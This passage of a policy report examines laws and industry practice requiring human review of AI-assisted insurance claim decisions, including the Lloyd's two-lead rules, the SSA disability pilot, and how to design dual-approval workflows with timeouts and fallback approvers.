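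A staff analysis of an earlier version, the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), sets out what the reviewer would have had to do. Before an insurer denied a claim or reduced a payment, a "qualified human professional" would have had to:

- analyze the claim independently of any AI system
- check the accuracy of the AI's output
- determine that the policy did not require the payment

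The insurer would have had to record who made the decision, when, and on what basis, including anything the AI contributed. Its denial letter would have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

The Florida bill defined a qualified professional as anyone with legal authority in the state to adjust or deny claims, so one adjuster could have done everything the bill required. If the van's insurer had refused to pay because the claimant's disc was already damaged, the bill would have required an independent analysis of that medical question, but the person doing it would not have needed any medical training. Health insurance laws have roughly the opposite gap, since they require a clinician but seldom anyone who understands the policy. A New Jersey bill, A5494, also applies beyond health insurance.

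For most other kinds of insurance, regulators rely on general guidance. The NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. The bulletin covers every type of insurance that states regulate, and every stage from pricing to paying claims. It states that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, that insurers should have written policies and controls, and that regulators may ask how insurers test their systems. It lets each insurer decide who should approve which decisions. An insurer could report dual sign-off as one of its controls, but could comply equally well with a different one.

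Colorado goes somewhat further and requires life insurers to set up a governance and risk management framework. Similar rules for health and auto insurers were due to take effect there in October 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

### What counts as a review

In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says most of the state legislation he has seen would require a human to sign off on AI's proposed decisions without specifying what that means. He argues that the laws offer no clear way to tell how much review is enough, and that over time people get lazy and sign whatever the computer suggests.

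This description fits Indiana's law, which requires only a review of the medical record. It fits less well for California and Washington, whose laws list what the clinician must consider, and for Utah, whose law forbids relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Florida's bill would have addressed more of the objection than any of these laws by requiring an independent analysis of the claim and a separate check of the AI's output.

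But a list of things to consider doesn't specify how carefully to consider them. A physician could read the software's summary of a patient's history, find that it supports the software's recommendation, and sign. She would miss anything the summary left out, but it would be hard to prove that she hadn't considered the history. Neither California nor Washington sets a minimum time for a review or requires the clinician to form a view before seeing the recommendation. Schwarcz is therefore mostly right about the amount of review, even where a legislature has specified what the review must cover.

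A legislature might reasonably avoid setting more detailed rules for review. Some denials, such as those of duplicate requests, take a minute to justify. A fixed minimum review time would waste effort on those and still be too short for a 900-page file. Professional judgment is also hard to define in a statute. The usual alternative is to require insurers to keep evidence of how their reviewers work, and laws differ a good deal in what they require.

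Alabama requires very little evidence. An insurer can satisfy the main requirements with a signed statement (an attestation) from its representative, who may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside vendors. If the insurance department finds repeated violations that amount to a general business practice, it can fine the insurer up to $5,000 or revoke its license.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires the software to produce and keep audit logs. The insurer must also disclose to regulators where it uses AI, the human reviewer's qualifications, and whether a human must approve an adverse decision.

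Washington instead requires insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials involved help from AI, according to the National Law Review. Maryland insurers must report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI, and the state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant increase, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Regulators could use these figures to spot an insurer that starts refusing far more care after buying new software. But the figures would not show the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, known as the override rate, because they leave out denials that a clinician prevented. Regulators would need to ask for the override rate as well to find out whether clinicians were just signing.

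### Rules that involve two people

Several laws divide a decision between two roles, or require one person to consult another, without requiring two approvals.

Among the 2026 statutes, Georgia's new law comes closest to requiring two human reviewers. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), AI may not issue a denial until a qualified "natural person" conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates". This most naturally means that one person runs the review and another supplies medical judgment, but the text doesn't prevent a clinical peer from conducting the review alone. The software may not override the peer's judgment. However, the law doesn't define participation or specify what happens if the person running the review disagrees with the peer.

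An earlier Georgia law, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 197* (2025), requires the reviewer to make an effort to discuss the case with the treating provider, someone outside the insurer, before denying care as unnecessary. The provider knows the case and wants the care approved, so their opinion may expose more errors than a colleague's would, but they cannot veto a denial.

Colorado's law bars insurers from denying care on AI output alone without a clinician's approval and "a review of the health benefit plan's terms of coverage". An insurer might assign these reviews to a medical reviewer and a coverage specialist, but the clinician is the only person whose approval the law requires. The law doesn't specify who must review the coverage terms, or whether a person must do it at all.

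Minnesota has long required a physician to review the case and make the decision when a utilization review organization concludes that it should deny care for clinical reasons. The Minnesota Legislature reproduces this statute in a recent bill. The physician's specialty must be the same as, or similar to, that of a provider who typically treats the condition. In 2026 the state added that AI may not issue the denial itself, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz*. The statute doesn't appear to require a human to reach the initial conclusion, so software followed by one physician would probably satisfy it.

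California's workers' compensation law assigns different decisions to different roles. When an injured worker's doctor requests treatment, an adjuster may approve it, but only a physician competent in the clinical issues may reduce or refuse it on medical grounds. The adjuster can separately dispute whether the employer is liable for the injury. Each professional decides the questions they know about, but neither has to approve the other's decision, so one person can wrongly approve or refuse an expensive operation without a second signature.

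A federal regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, requires a second medical opinion for some appeals under private employers' benefit plans, including health and disability plans. If a claimant appeals a denial that rests on a medical judgment, the person deciding the appeal must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. That professional may not be someone the plan consulted about the original denial, or that person's subordinate. The person deciding the appeal must also be new to the case and may not defer to the original decision.

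In some ways this appeal process is better designed than a second signature, because it rules out deference to the original decision and brings in new people with distinct roles. But it has weaknesses as a check on AI. It applies only if the insurer refuses the claim and the claimant appeals. The decision-maker has to consult the health professional but doesn't have to follow the advice. The regulation also doesn't prevent the original reviewer and the new professional from reading the same AI summary.

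One law, Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, does require two people to check an AI system's output, but it covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by face recognition, and not insurance. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The word "separately" suggests that each person must check the match rather than just sign off on it. Both people answer the same question, however, so they don't have distinct roles.

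The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when insurers use it for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. Claims handling, car insurance and home insurance aren't on the high-risk list. For these high-risk uses, Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output, but it doesn't require two reviewers. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

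### Federal limits on state law

The state laws don't cover a large share of people with health insurance. Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurance company only to process claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law on workplace benefits, generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance rules. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-insured plans, according to KFF. Two people with the same insurer's name on their cards could therefore have different rights, because state law guarantees a clinician's decision only to the one whose employer buys insurance.

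ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the federal government has not explained what this means when software does part of the review. The 2010 health reform law extended ERISA's rules on claims and appeals to other private health coverage. It also gave patients a further appeal to a reviewer independent of the plan.

Government programs have separate rules, which KFF summarizes:

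- In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, insurers may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must review any denial on medical grounds.
- In Medicaid plans run by private companies, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny care. The rules don't mention AI.
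- In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, a pilot in six states pays AI companies to help make prior authorization decisions for certain services.

In 2025, many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues. The pledge could help people in self-insured plans if insurers honor it for those plans too. But it is voluntary, and like most of the state laws, it doesn't define what counts as a review.

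The federal government may also try to remove some of the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules that he considers excessive. In it, he set up a task force to challenge those rules in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that keep them. His administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protection laws. A rule that only a clinician may deny care could plausibly count as either a cumbersome AI law or a general consumer protection law.

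Insurers have complained about the growing number of state laws. AHIP, the main trade group for health insurers, told KFF Health News that it wants a consistent national approach. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, said that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued that the choice is between state regulation and none, because the administration has also been removing federal rules.

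The executive order may not survive a challenge. Carmel Shachar, a health law scholar at Harvard, thought a challenge would very likely succeed. She pointed out that the power to override state law generally comes from Congress, which has twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. The order has not stopped states from legislating either, and six months after it they were increasingly doing so, according to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026). California alone enacted more than 20 AI laws in about a week that autumn, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

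The main court case so far has concerned Colorado's general statute on discrimination by AI systems, rather than a law specific to insurance. The AI company xAI sued to block the statute in April 2026, with the Justice Department's support, according to Manatt Health. Colorado replaced it with a much weaker one in May. Less than three weeks later, the state approved its law on health insurance denials, which regulates insurers and has no rules on how developers build their models. A draft federal bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models. If it passed in that form, states could probably still decide who must sign a denial.

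## How insurers already use two approvers for large claims

None of the state laws above requires an insurer to get two approvals for a large payment, but some insurers have done so for decades. Lloyd's of London publishes its two-approver rule and has twice raised the amounts at which it applies, so its reasons and some of its data are public.

### The lead and the second lead

Lloyd's is a marketplace, not a single insurer. Investors put money into syndicates, each run by a company called a managing agent. Several syndicates often share one policy so that none bears a large loss alone. If eight syndicates insure a factory and it burns down, the owner could in principle have to persuade eight managing agents to pay.

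Since 1998, a market-wide scheme at Lloyd's has limited the number of decision-makers on a claim. Lloyd's (2023) says in *Guidance on the Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements* that the scheme aims for one decision-maker per claim, and no more than two managing agents for a complex one. The policy usually names a lead syndicate and a second lead. On a standard claim, the lead's managing agent decides alone, and the decision binds all the other syndicates. Under Lloyd's published rules, the lead's managing agent decides a complex claim "in agreement with" the second lead's managing agent. The two must agree to refuse a claim as well as to pay it.

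The second lead has some independence from the lead. A managing agent can't use the same claims team for both roles, and the second lead has its own syndicate's money at stake. Each managing agent also owes reasonable care to the syndicates that follow its decision. Those syndicates can recover up to £5 million from it for one badly handled claim, or £2 million if the claim dates from before 2024. An adjuster and a medical reviewer employed by the same insurer normally have much less at stake.

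The second lead can read the lead's comments in an electronic file, so its review isn't blind. Outside experts, such as engineers, accountants and lawyers, send both leads the same reports, so a mistake in an engineer's report could mislead both firms. The lead appoints these experts and has the final say if the second lead objects.

The two leads at Lloyd's are different firms with the same role. Advisers supply specialist knowledge but have no veto. In the earlier example, two adjusters missed nearly twice as many errors as an adjuster and a medical reviewer. Experience at Lloyd's is therefore better evidence of how much time a second approver adds than of what errors an approver from a different profession would catch.

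### Which claims need both

The thresholds have risen a good deal since 2020.

| Period | Amount at which a claim becomes complex |
|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | £250,000 for most classes, £500,000 for energy and property treaty reinsurance |
| April 2020 to May 2023 | £500,000 for most classes, £1 million for energy and property treaty reinsurance |
| Since June 2023 | £1 million for liability to third parties, £2 million for the customer's own losses, £5 million for non-proportional treaty reinsurance |

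Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy, and the non-proportional kind typically pays their losses above a set amount. All the thresholds apply to the Lloyd's syndicates' share of a claim, so a claim whose total is far above a threshold can still be classed as standard if companies outside Lloyd's insure most of it.

Lloyd's made the first increase as an emergency measure during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Claims handling* (Lloyd's, 2020) set it to expire at the end of that year, but the higher amounts were still in force in January 2023, when Lloyd's proposed the second increase. The rise was steep for some classes. *Proposed Allocation of Risk Codes to Financial Thresholds Schedule* (Lloyd's, 2023) raised the threshold for personal accident and sickness policies from £500,000 to £2 million, although claims on those policies often depend on medical judgment.

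At Lloyd's, the lead must measure a claim's size by what the customer claims or is likely to claim, regardless of what the lead expects to pay. A £3 million fire claim therefore counts as £3 million even if the lead thinks it is worthless. This avoids a problem with the authority limits described earlier, under which a proposal to pay nothing needs no senior approval.

Some claims need both leads regardless of size. Before 2023 there were 15 such non-financial triggers, and Lloyd's cut them to three:

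- a legal dispute between the customer and the syndicates, including a contested denial
- a demand for damages beyond what the policy provides, for example because the insurers acted in bad faith
- an allegation that the insurers broke regulations

The first trigger protects only customers who contest a refusal. If the customer doesn't complain, a single decision-maker can wrongly refuse a £200,000 claim.

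Suppose Lloyd's syndicates had insured all of the delivery van's liability. The injured driver's $650,000 demand would have been well above the threshold before 2020, but it is well below the current £1 million, so the lead would now decide alone. Her lawsuit against the van's owner would not involve the second lead unless it also named the insurers.

The severity of her injury would not bring in the second lead either. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements (CLA)*, a practice note from the managing agents' trade body, a serious injury or death does not by itself require a second approver. The lead adds a "watchlist" code to alert the other syndicates to the claim. Lloyd's drew these codes from its old list of 15 triggers, so serious injury presumably used to require a second lead.

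Lloyd's adopted the thresholds and three triggers it had proposed, but not a proposal to let the lead alone approve advisers' fees on complex claims. Both leads must still agree to those fees. *Receipt and assignment of claims*, on the Lloyd's website, sets out the same two-lead rule and triggers. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Co-Lead Binders & the Co-Lead Claims Agreement* (2025) also describes one approver for standard claims and two for complex ones.

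### Why Lloyd's wanted fewer second approvals

In its consultation document *Lloyd's Claims Scheme*, Lloyd's (2023) argued that the market was using too many skilled people as "a second pair of eyes" on claims that one firm could handle. A high value didn't necessarily make a claim complicated, and the 15 triggers were catching some quite small claims. Brokers, who present claims on customers' behalf, wanted to deal with one firm wherever possible. About 30 managing agents gave their views beforehand. Those that usually follow other firms' decisions still saw a benefit in two reviews of truly complex claims, and they wanted more information about the rest.

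In 2020, Lloyd's estimated that removing the second lead saved an average of about three days per transaction, or step that needs a response. The first increase in thresholds moved around 2,300 claims and 16,000 related transactions to a single lead. That is about seven transactions per claim, so a claim could spend about three weeks waiting for second approvals if the waits came one after another.

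The consultation document has no figures on how often a second lead changed an outcome. Lloyd's cited the views of claims professionals and unspecified data on claim volumes. The professionals had watched the process for years and may well have been right that second leads seldom caught errors in routine claims (the quantity *e* in the earlier formula). But people who sign hundreds of files without objecting could reach that conclusion either because the files were sound or because they had stopped reading them closely. Lloyd's could have learned more by having a second firm review a random sample of claims that one lead had already decided.

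### Deciding again at each step

Since 2023, before deciding a claim that meets a trigger, the two leads must consider whether the second lead will "add value" at that stage. If not, they reclassify the claim from complex to standard, which removes the second approver, and record their reasons. They repeat this assessment at every transaction. In its summary of the rules, Lloyd's (2024) says it expects very few claims to remain complex throughout.

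On a factory fire claim, for example, the second lead might help decide whether the policy covers the cause, step aside while routine repair bills come in, and return if the owner disputes the final sum. The second review then happens only when there is something to decide. An insurer could use a medical reviewer in the same way, to assess a request for a second operation but not each physiotherapy invoice.

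The leads may also drop the second review for reasons unrelated to its value. In kidnap and ransom cases, for example, Lloyd's allows a single approver in exceptional circumstances so that fewer people know the details.

A claim can look simple because the lead has missed the difficulty. If the lead overlooks an exclusion in the policy, it won't see that there is a coverage question for a second firm to help with. So it matters who can remove the second approver. From 2020 to 2023, the lead could do so alone. Under the current rules, both must agree to the removal as long as the claim still meets a trigger. This is safer, but Lloyd's notes that managing agents don't expect payment for deciding claims on others' behalf, so a busy second lead has some reason to agree to leave. Once the second lead has left, the lead decides whether to bring it back.

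An insurer that used this two-approver arrangement for AI recommendations would have to decide whether the software may suggest dropping the medical reviewer. If the software leaves a scan out of its summary, that could also make the reviewer seem unnecessary.

### When the two leads disagree

The leads must first discuss the matter and use their best endeavours to settle it. If they fail, the lead calls a meeting of all the syndicates on the policy. A senior representative of the lead, or that person's nominee, chairs the meeting, and those attending try to reach a consensus. Syndicates that hold at least half of the Lloyd's share can also demand a meeting at any time, even if the two leads agree.

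The rules provide no vote or tie-breaker, and they require only that the lead set a "reasonable" time for the meeting. A stricter timetable applies when a managing agent wants to bring a legal claim against another over how it handled a claim. Senior staff have 14 days to resolve the dispute, then board members have 21 days, and then the dispute goes to mediation. The last step is arbitration, which a managing agent may start only if its board concludes that the other side failed to take reasonable care and that this seriously harmed its syndicate.

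This procedure suits firms that share a loss and will do business with each other again next year. It gives the customer no way to force a decision, and the chair comes from one of the two sides. When an adjuster and a medical reviewer at the same insurer disagree, their employer can name someone to decide.

### One approver for smaller claims

Large policies in London often combine Lloyd's syndicates with ordinary insurance companies. The Lloyd's rules don't bind the companies, so even a modest claim could need approval from both groups. In 2018 the market introduced the Single Claims Agreement Party, a contract clause that lets one lead insurer decide for everyone. Insurers choose whether to accept the clause when they agree to the policy. Insurance Journal's *London Market Single Claims Agreement Launched to Improve Claims Handling* (2018) quotes the market bodies as limiting it to "non-complex"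 payments of up to £250,000. That limit applies to the whole claim under the shared contract.

*Single Claims Agreement Party*, a Lloyd's publication, reports that 43% of Lloyd's claims already needed only one approver, and that a clause allowing a single approver could cover another 44%. That would have left about one claim in eight needing two approvers. Lloyd's also found that response times were 51% shorter with one approver than with two. Part of the difference may be because the claims that needed two approvers were larger or harder.

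Authority limits also apply when a managing agent hires an outside firm to handle claims. According to Lloyd's guidance, such a firm can usually decide claims only up to a specified amount. Lloyd's advises managing agents to consider a different limit when the firm acts for every syndicate on a policy rather than for only one group of them. The two-lead rule applies in addition to these limits. It determines which companies must agree, while each company decides how many of its own staff must sign before it answers.

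### A medical signature on disability claims

US Social Security disability insurance, a government program, comes closer to pairing an adjuster with a medical reviewer. It normally requires two people for claims of every size. Under the Social Security Administration's *Making disability determinations*, a disability examiner and a medical or psychological consultant at a state agency decide most claims together. The examiner is a layperson trained in evaluating disability. The Administration's *New Disability Claims Process* (2001) describes the two as a team "jointly responsible" for the decision.

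In 1999 the agency began a pilot that let examiners at 20 sites decide many claims without a medical consultant's signature. Some decisions still required one, such as denials involving mental impairments. The agency hoped to speed up decisions and free the consultants for the hardest claims.

Claims moved faster at sites piloting a single decisionmaker. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Single Decisionmaker Model* (2013) examined 3,900 claims from 2011. Claims for back disorders took an average of 100 days at ordinary sites and 26 days less at pilot sites. The SSA's quality office compared a wider range of claims and adjusted for differences between sites and impairments. It estimated that extending the pilot nationwide would save about 11 days per claim, according to *The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (Social Security Advisory Board, 2015).

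The quality office also found fewer errors in the claims that examiners decided alone, but this does not show that the medical signature added delay without improving accuracy. Each site used its own method to choose which claims to decide without a consultant, and sites may have chosen the easy ones. Examiners could also discuss a claim with a consultant informally, so some decisions with one signature reflected two people's thinking, and the agency kept no reliable record of these discussions.

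The accuracy measure was also weak. Reviewers counted an error only if they disagreed with the basis for a decision and the mistake had changed the result. The Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the government on Social Security, urged caution about this measure. The same quality office had reported similarly high accuracy for judges' decisions on appeals, while another part of the agency was correcting or sending back 20% to 25% of those that were favorable. After 16 years of the pilot, the board could not recommend keeping or ending it because the agency had never planned how to collect the data.

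It isn't clear whether the medical signature made approval less likely. The quality office estimated that dropping it nationwide would lead to about 18,000 more approvals. In the inspector general's sample of back claims, half of the pilot sites approved 61% of claims after appeals, the other half approved 52%, and ordinary sites approved 57%. The pilot sites with the 61% rate had also removed a stage of appeal, so the signature may not explain the difference.

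The agency's actuaries estimated that ending the pilot would save significant money because fewer people would receive benefits. Those savings would be an improvement only if the people refused were not disabled. The Advisory Board, by contrast, held that the extra cost would be justified if examiners were making faster decisions that complied with the rules. A private insurer would face the same choice in judging a medical reviewer. If it counts every reduced payment as a success, it will credit the reviewer even when a valid claim is refused.

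The consultant's signature also made a decision count as a medical opinion on appeal, where an examiner's decision alone carried no weight as evidence. This gave the agency a reason to keep the signature even if it seldom changed a first decision.

The agency later ended the pilot. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Operational Approach Eliminating Backlogs Social Security Disability Program* cites a December 2018 federal notice of the pilot's end.

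In a related experiment, the agency used software to choose which claims needed only one approver. A statistical model flagged claims that were likely to succeed and easy to document. From 2010, examiners everywhere could approve these claims alone, along with claims for certain very severe conditions, but this authority did not let them refuse claims alone. According to J. J. Keller's *Quick disability determination process*, a flagged claim went back to the ordinary process if an examiner could not approve it in full.

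The quality office estimated that this saved about three days per claim and led to about 250 more approvals. It found no significant change in accuracy, but the sample was too small for a proper analysis. The regulation set the examiners' authority to expire on December 28, 2018.

This arrangement used software to speed up approvals while normally keeping a medical check on denials. It resembles Washington's prior authorization law, except that a person approved each claim.

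### Human review of AI in the Lloyd's market

The Lloyd's rules and the disability pilot both predate the AI tools that insurers now use. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) collected 39 responses from managing agents and syndicates that represent over 60% of the market's capacity. Of the respondents, 62% required human review of AI outputs or decisions, 54% had made specific people or teams responsible for each AI system, and 36% had not yet fully defined who was accountable.

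The firms described their own policies, and the survey results don't separate review by one person from review by two. The figure also covers many uses besides claims decisions. Firms mostly used generative AI to summarize reports and write meeting notes. In claims, they used AI to prepare board summaries and categorize claims. For many of these firms, mandatory human review may therefore mean that someone reads a summary before sending it on. In Insurance Insider's *AI still far from being foundational part of claims process*, Janine Powell, the association's claims director, said that most firms were trying AI on low-value, repetitive tasks.

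Such policies are much less specific than the two-lead rule, which names the two firms, defines the claims they must decide together and sets out what happens if they disagree. A complex claim at Lloyd's still needs both leads even if one uses AI to read the file. The association warns that if many firms come to rely on the same vendors' models, their errors could be correlated across the market. Respondents rated this a relatively low concern, which is reasonable while the software mainly writes summaries for boards. Correlated errors would matter more if both leads used the same product to read a claim file.

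## Deadlines, timeouts and fallback approvers

Under dual sign-off, either approver can hold up a case by not answering. An insurer has to decide in advance how long each approver has to respond and what happens if they don't. A timeout is the time limit after which the software forwards an unanswered approval request or handles it by a set rule. A fallback approver is a qualified substitute who receives the request when the original approver doesn't answer.

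*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts the actions of AI systems into three tiers. The system takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps a person informed when it takes medium-risk actions, and waits for explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. The page lists approval steps without timeouts or fallbacks as a common mistake, because work can stall indefinitely when a reviewer is away. AWS is advising customers on how to use its own products, and it gives no data on how well such workflows perform.

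### The approval workflow

The van claim clearly belongs in the top tier. With two approvers, it could pass through these states:

1. Recommendation frozen. The software saves its recommendation and every document behind it as one numbered version. Anyone who changes either one creates a new version.
2. Both requests sent. The adjuster and the medical reviewer receive their requests at the same moment, and a timer starts for each.
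3. One approval in. The system records the answer but doesn't show it to the other approver. Nobody can make the offer yet.
4. Both in. The system checks that two different people, each qualified for their role, have approved the same version.
5. Disagreement. At least one approver rejects the recommendation or wants to change it. The two discuss it, and a named third person decides if they can't agree. Any new figure sends the case back to state 1.
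6. Timeout. A timer has run out without an answer.
7. Fallback. A substitute in the missing approver's role receives a new request with its own timer.
8. Final action. The insurer pays, denies or makes the offer, notifies the claimant and stores a record of who decided what.

A smooth case skips states 5 to 7.

Ordinary payment software can already do much of this. Vitesse's *Approvals*, documentation from a company that handles insurers' payments, describes approval steps that run in sequence or in parallel. Each step needs a different person, and nobody can approve their own request. The system blocks a request if no approval rule matches it or more than one does. However, it automatically approves requests from other computer systems unless Vitesse sets a different rule. An insurer whose claims software sends payments this way could bypass both approvers without noticing, so it should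 make the payment system check for both approvals too.

People who can edit the list of approvers can also get around the rule. *Four-Eyes Approvals*, from Atlar, another payments supplier, describes a setting that requires two people to approve any change to users or approval chains. It advises customers to invite each person only once, so that nobody can act as two users.

### What each request contains

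AWS recommends that an approval request include the proposed action, the AI's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the AI did. For the van claim, the request would state the $400,000 offer and the argument for it. The impact assessment would cover the $650,000 demand and the release that would end the claim, and the history would list the documents the software read.

The two approvers also need different questions. The adjuster judges whether the policy applies, who was at fault and whether the amount is reasonable, while the medical reviewer judges whether the crash damaged the disc and whether the claimant needs a second operation. Each request should also include the version number, a link to the original records, the deadline and what will happen if the approver misses it.

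AWS wants the AI's reasoning in the request so that the reviewer can decide quickly. Speed is a questionable aim for a $400,000 claim because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. The system could instead withhold the AI's reasoning until the medical reviewer has recorded her own answer.

Approvers need more choices than yes and no. *Prior Authorization API*, a page from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, lists three permitted responses to a doctor's request: approve it, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for more information. An approver inside the insurer should have the same three choices, plus the option to decline to review the case because of a conflict of interest or a gap in expertise. Declining would send the request to the fallback approver without waiting for the timer to run out.

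### When an approval lapses

An approval should apply to only one version of a case and lapse if someone changes the recommendation or adds a document. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could collect two approvals for a $40,000 settlement and then change the amount to $400,000. Honest changes will be far more common. For example, the medical reviewer might accept the cost of a second operation on Monday, and on Tuesday a new scan might arrive that suggests the first operation worked.

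Showing both approvers what has changed and asking each to approve again is a better compromise than cancelling only the approval that the change affects, because then someone would have to judge which changes matter to whom. If the adjuster cuts the offer to $320,000 for shared fault, the medical findings stay the same. But a new wage record, which looks like the adjuster's concern, might show that the claimant took three weeks off with back pain a year before the crash. Approving again after a minor correction may take a minute.

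If a round of approvals takes 12 hours on average and a quarter of rounds end with a change that restarts the process, the average total rises to 16 hours.

### How long two approvals take

Sending a request to both approvers at once is faster on average than sending it to one after the other. Suppose each approver takes 8 hours to answer on average, independently of the other, and response times follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers come fairly quickly and a few take very long. If both receive the request at once, the first answer arrives after 4 hours on average and the second 8 hours later, for a total of 12 hours, and 90% of cases finish within 24 hours. If the second approver receives the request only after the first has answered, the average is 8 + 8 = 16 hours, and 80% of cases finish within 24 hours.

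An approver who has been silent for two days is probably on holiday, which is a good reason to have a timeout. The exponential model doesn't account for this. It still predicts an average wait of 8 more hours, the same as for an approver who received the request a minute ago.

Real response times can be more uneven than the model assumes. The Wisconsin health department's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025* covers about 165,000 non-urgent requests. Decisions took 3.1 days on average, with a median of 1.0 day. An exponential distribution with the same average would have a median of 2.1 days, so the typical request was faster than the model predicts, and a minority must have been much slower. These figures are for whole decisions, so they don't show how long any one approver took.

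National figures are similar but don't show how long the slow cases take. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected data from 14 large insurers and found a median response time of about one day for non-urgent requests. KFF thinks AI and electronic systems explain part of that speed. Insurers don't have to report how often they miss their deadlines, and a median gives little information about the few cases that need two approvers.

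Suppose each approver answers within a day 90% of the time. Both do so in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so 19% are still waiting after a day. If each role also has a fallback approver who answers within the next day 90% of the time, a role goes unanswered only when both people fail to answer in time, which happens in 1% of cases. With two roles, about 2% of cases are still waiting after two days.

### When everyone is away or busy

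The 2% figure assumes that the four people are absent for unrelated reasons, but public holidays, flu and computer failures tend to affect everyone at once. If nobody can answer for two days in 5% of cases, and each person still answers in 90% of cases overall, about 5.5% of cases are stuck after the second day, nearly three times as many as before. Adding a third or fourth person to each role could not bring the figure below 5%.

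A fallback approver in another city or at an outside firm helps more than one in the same office. This matters most for property insurers, since a hurricane can bring in thousands of claims on the same day it sends local staff home.

Heavy workloads have a similar effect. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length. The average time from request to answer is then the average review time divided by the share of working time that the reviewer has free. For reviews that take an hour on average, this gives:

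| Share of working time spent on reviews | Average working hours from request to answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

Going from 80% to 90% busy gives a reviewer only an eighth more work but doubles the time to an answer. Fallback approvers have their own cases too, so if a busy reviewer's unanswered requests push a fallback from 80% to 90%, the fallback's timers will also start to run out and the backlog will spread. AWS sensibly advises customers to monitor how many approvals are waiting. Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reading less of each file, a concern raised about physicians under time pressure at Cigna, a large US health insurer.

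### What happens when time runs out

An insurer has roughly five choices when an approver doesn't answer.

| Result of a timeout | Harm to the claimant | Loss to the insurer | Who gains from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a fallback | A short delay | The fallback's time | Few people, if the fallback is equally strict |
| Hold and alert a manager | A longer delay with no decision | Possible interest, penalties or a lawsuit | The insurer, which keeps the money for longer |
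| Pay the undisputed part | A delay on the rest | Little, if the agreed part is sound | The insurer, on the rest |
| Approve the claim | Little, except from unsuitable treatment | The full cost of an invalid claim | The claimant, or a dishonest employee |
| Deny the claim | Loss of valid payment or treatment | The cost of appeals and lawsuits | The insurer |

When an approver doesn't respond in time, the case should first go to a fallback approver, because this is the only option that still gets a second qualified opinion. This step isn't enough on its own, since the fallback may not respond either.

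AWS suggests that a system can fall back to "safe defaults" when reviewers are unavailable, but doesn't define them. Doing nothing is a safe default for many software actions, such as deleting a database, but it leaves an insurance claimant unpaid. Holding a case is acceptable only if an alert reaches someone who can find another approver and who also has a deadline.

Paying the undisputed part works well for some property claims. After a fire, the adjuster and an engineer might agree on $180,000 for the roof and contents while the engineer is still examining the foundations. The homeowners' bill of rights in the Florida Statutes (2024) entitles customers to receive, within 60 days, full payment, payment of the undisputed portion or a denial. Partial payment is much less useful if one approver hasn't answered at all. In the van case, almost all of the $400,000 depends on whether the crash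 caused the injury, so hardly any of it is undisputed until the medical reviewer answers.

Automatic denial is the worst choice for claimants, even if it happens rarely. In the earlier example with 800 valid claims and 200 invalid ones, requiring two people to agree on a denial led to 8 wrongful denials. If 2% of cases time out at random and the insurer denies them all, it wrongly denies about 16 more valid claims, roughly tripling the total to 24. The insurer would also save money whenever it had too few reviewers to meet the deadline. And where state law requires a clinician to make or review medical denials, an automatic denial would probably be illegal.

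Automatic approval does less damage in the same example. It pays about 3 more invalid claims, raising the total from 38 to about 41. But it weakens protection against fraud, because a dishonest adjuster can get a claim approved if the medical reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. He could submit an inflated settlement the evening before she goes on holiday.

"Approval" can also refer to either the claim or the software's recommendation, so the rule should specify what happens to the claim. If the software recommends a denial and silence counts as approval of that recommendation, the system has denied the claim.

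The best last resort depends on the kind of case. For urgent treatment, approval is the most defensible choice because a wrong refusal may do lasting harm. For a large settlement, where a wrong payment is hard to recover, it makes more sense to hold the case, alert a senior manager and tell the claimant's lawyer when to expect an answer.

### Who can be a fallback approver

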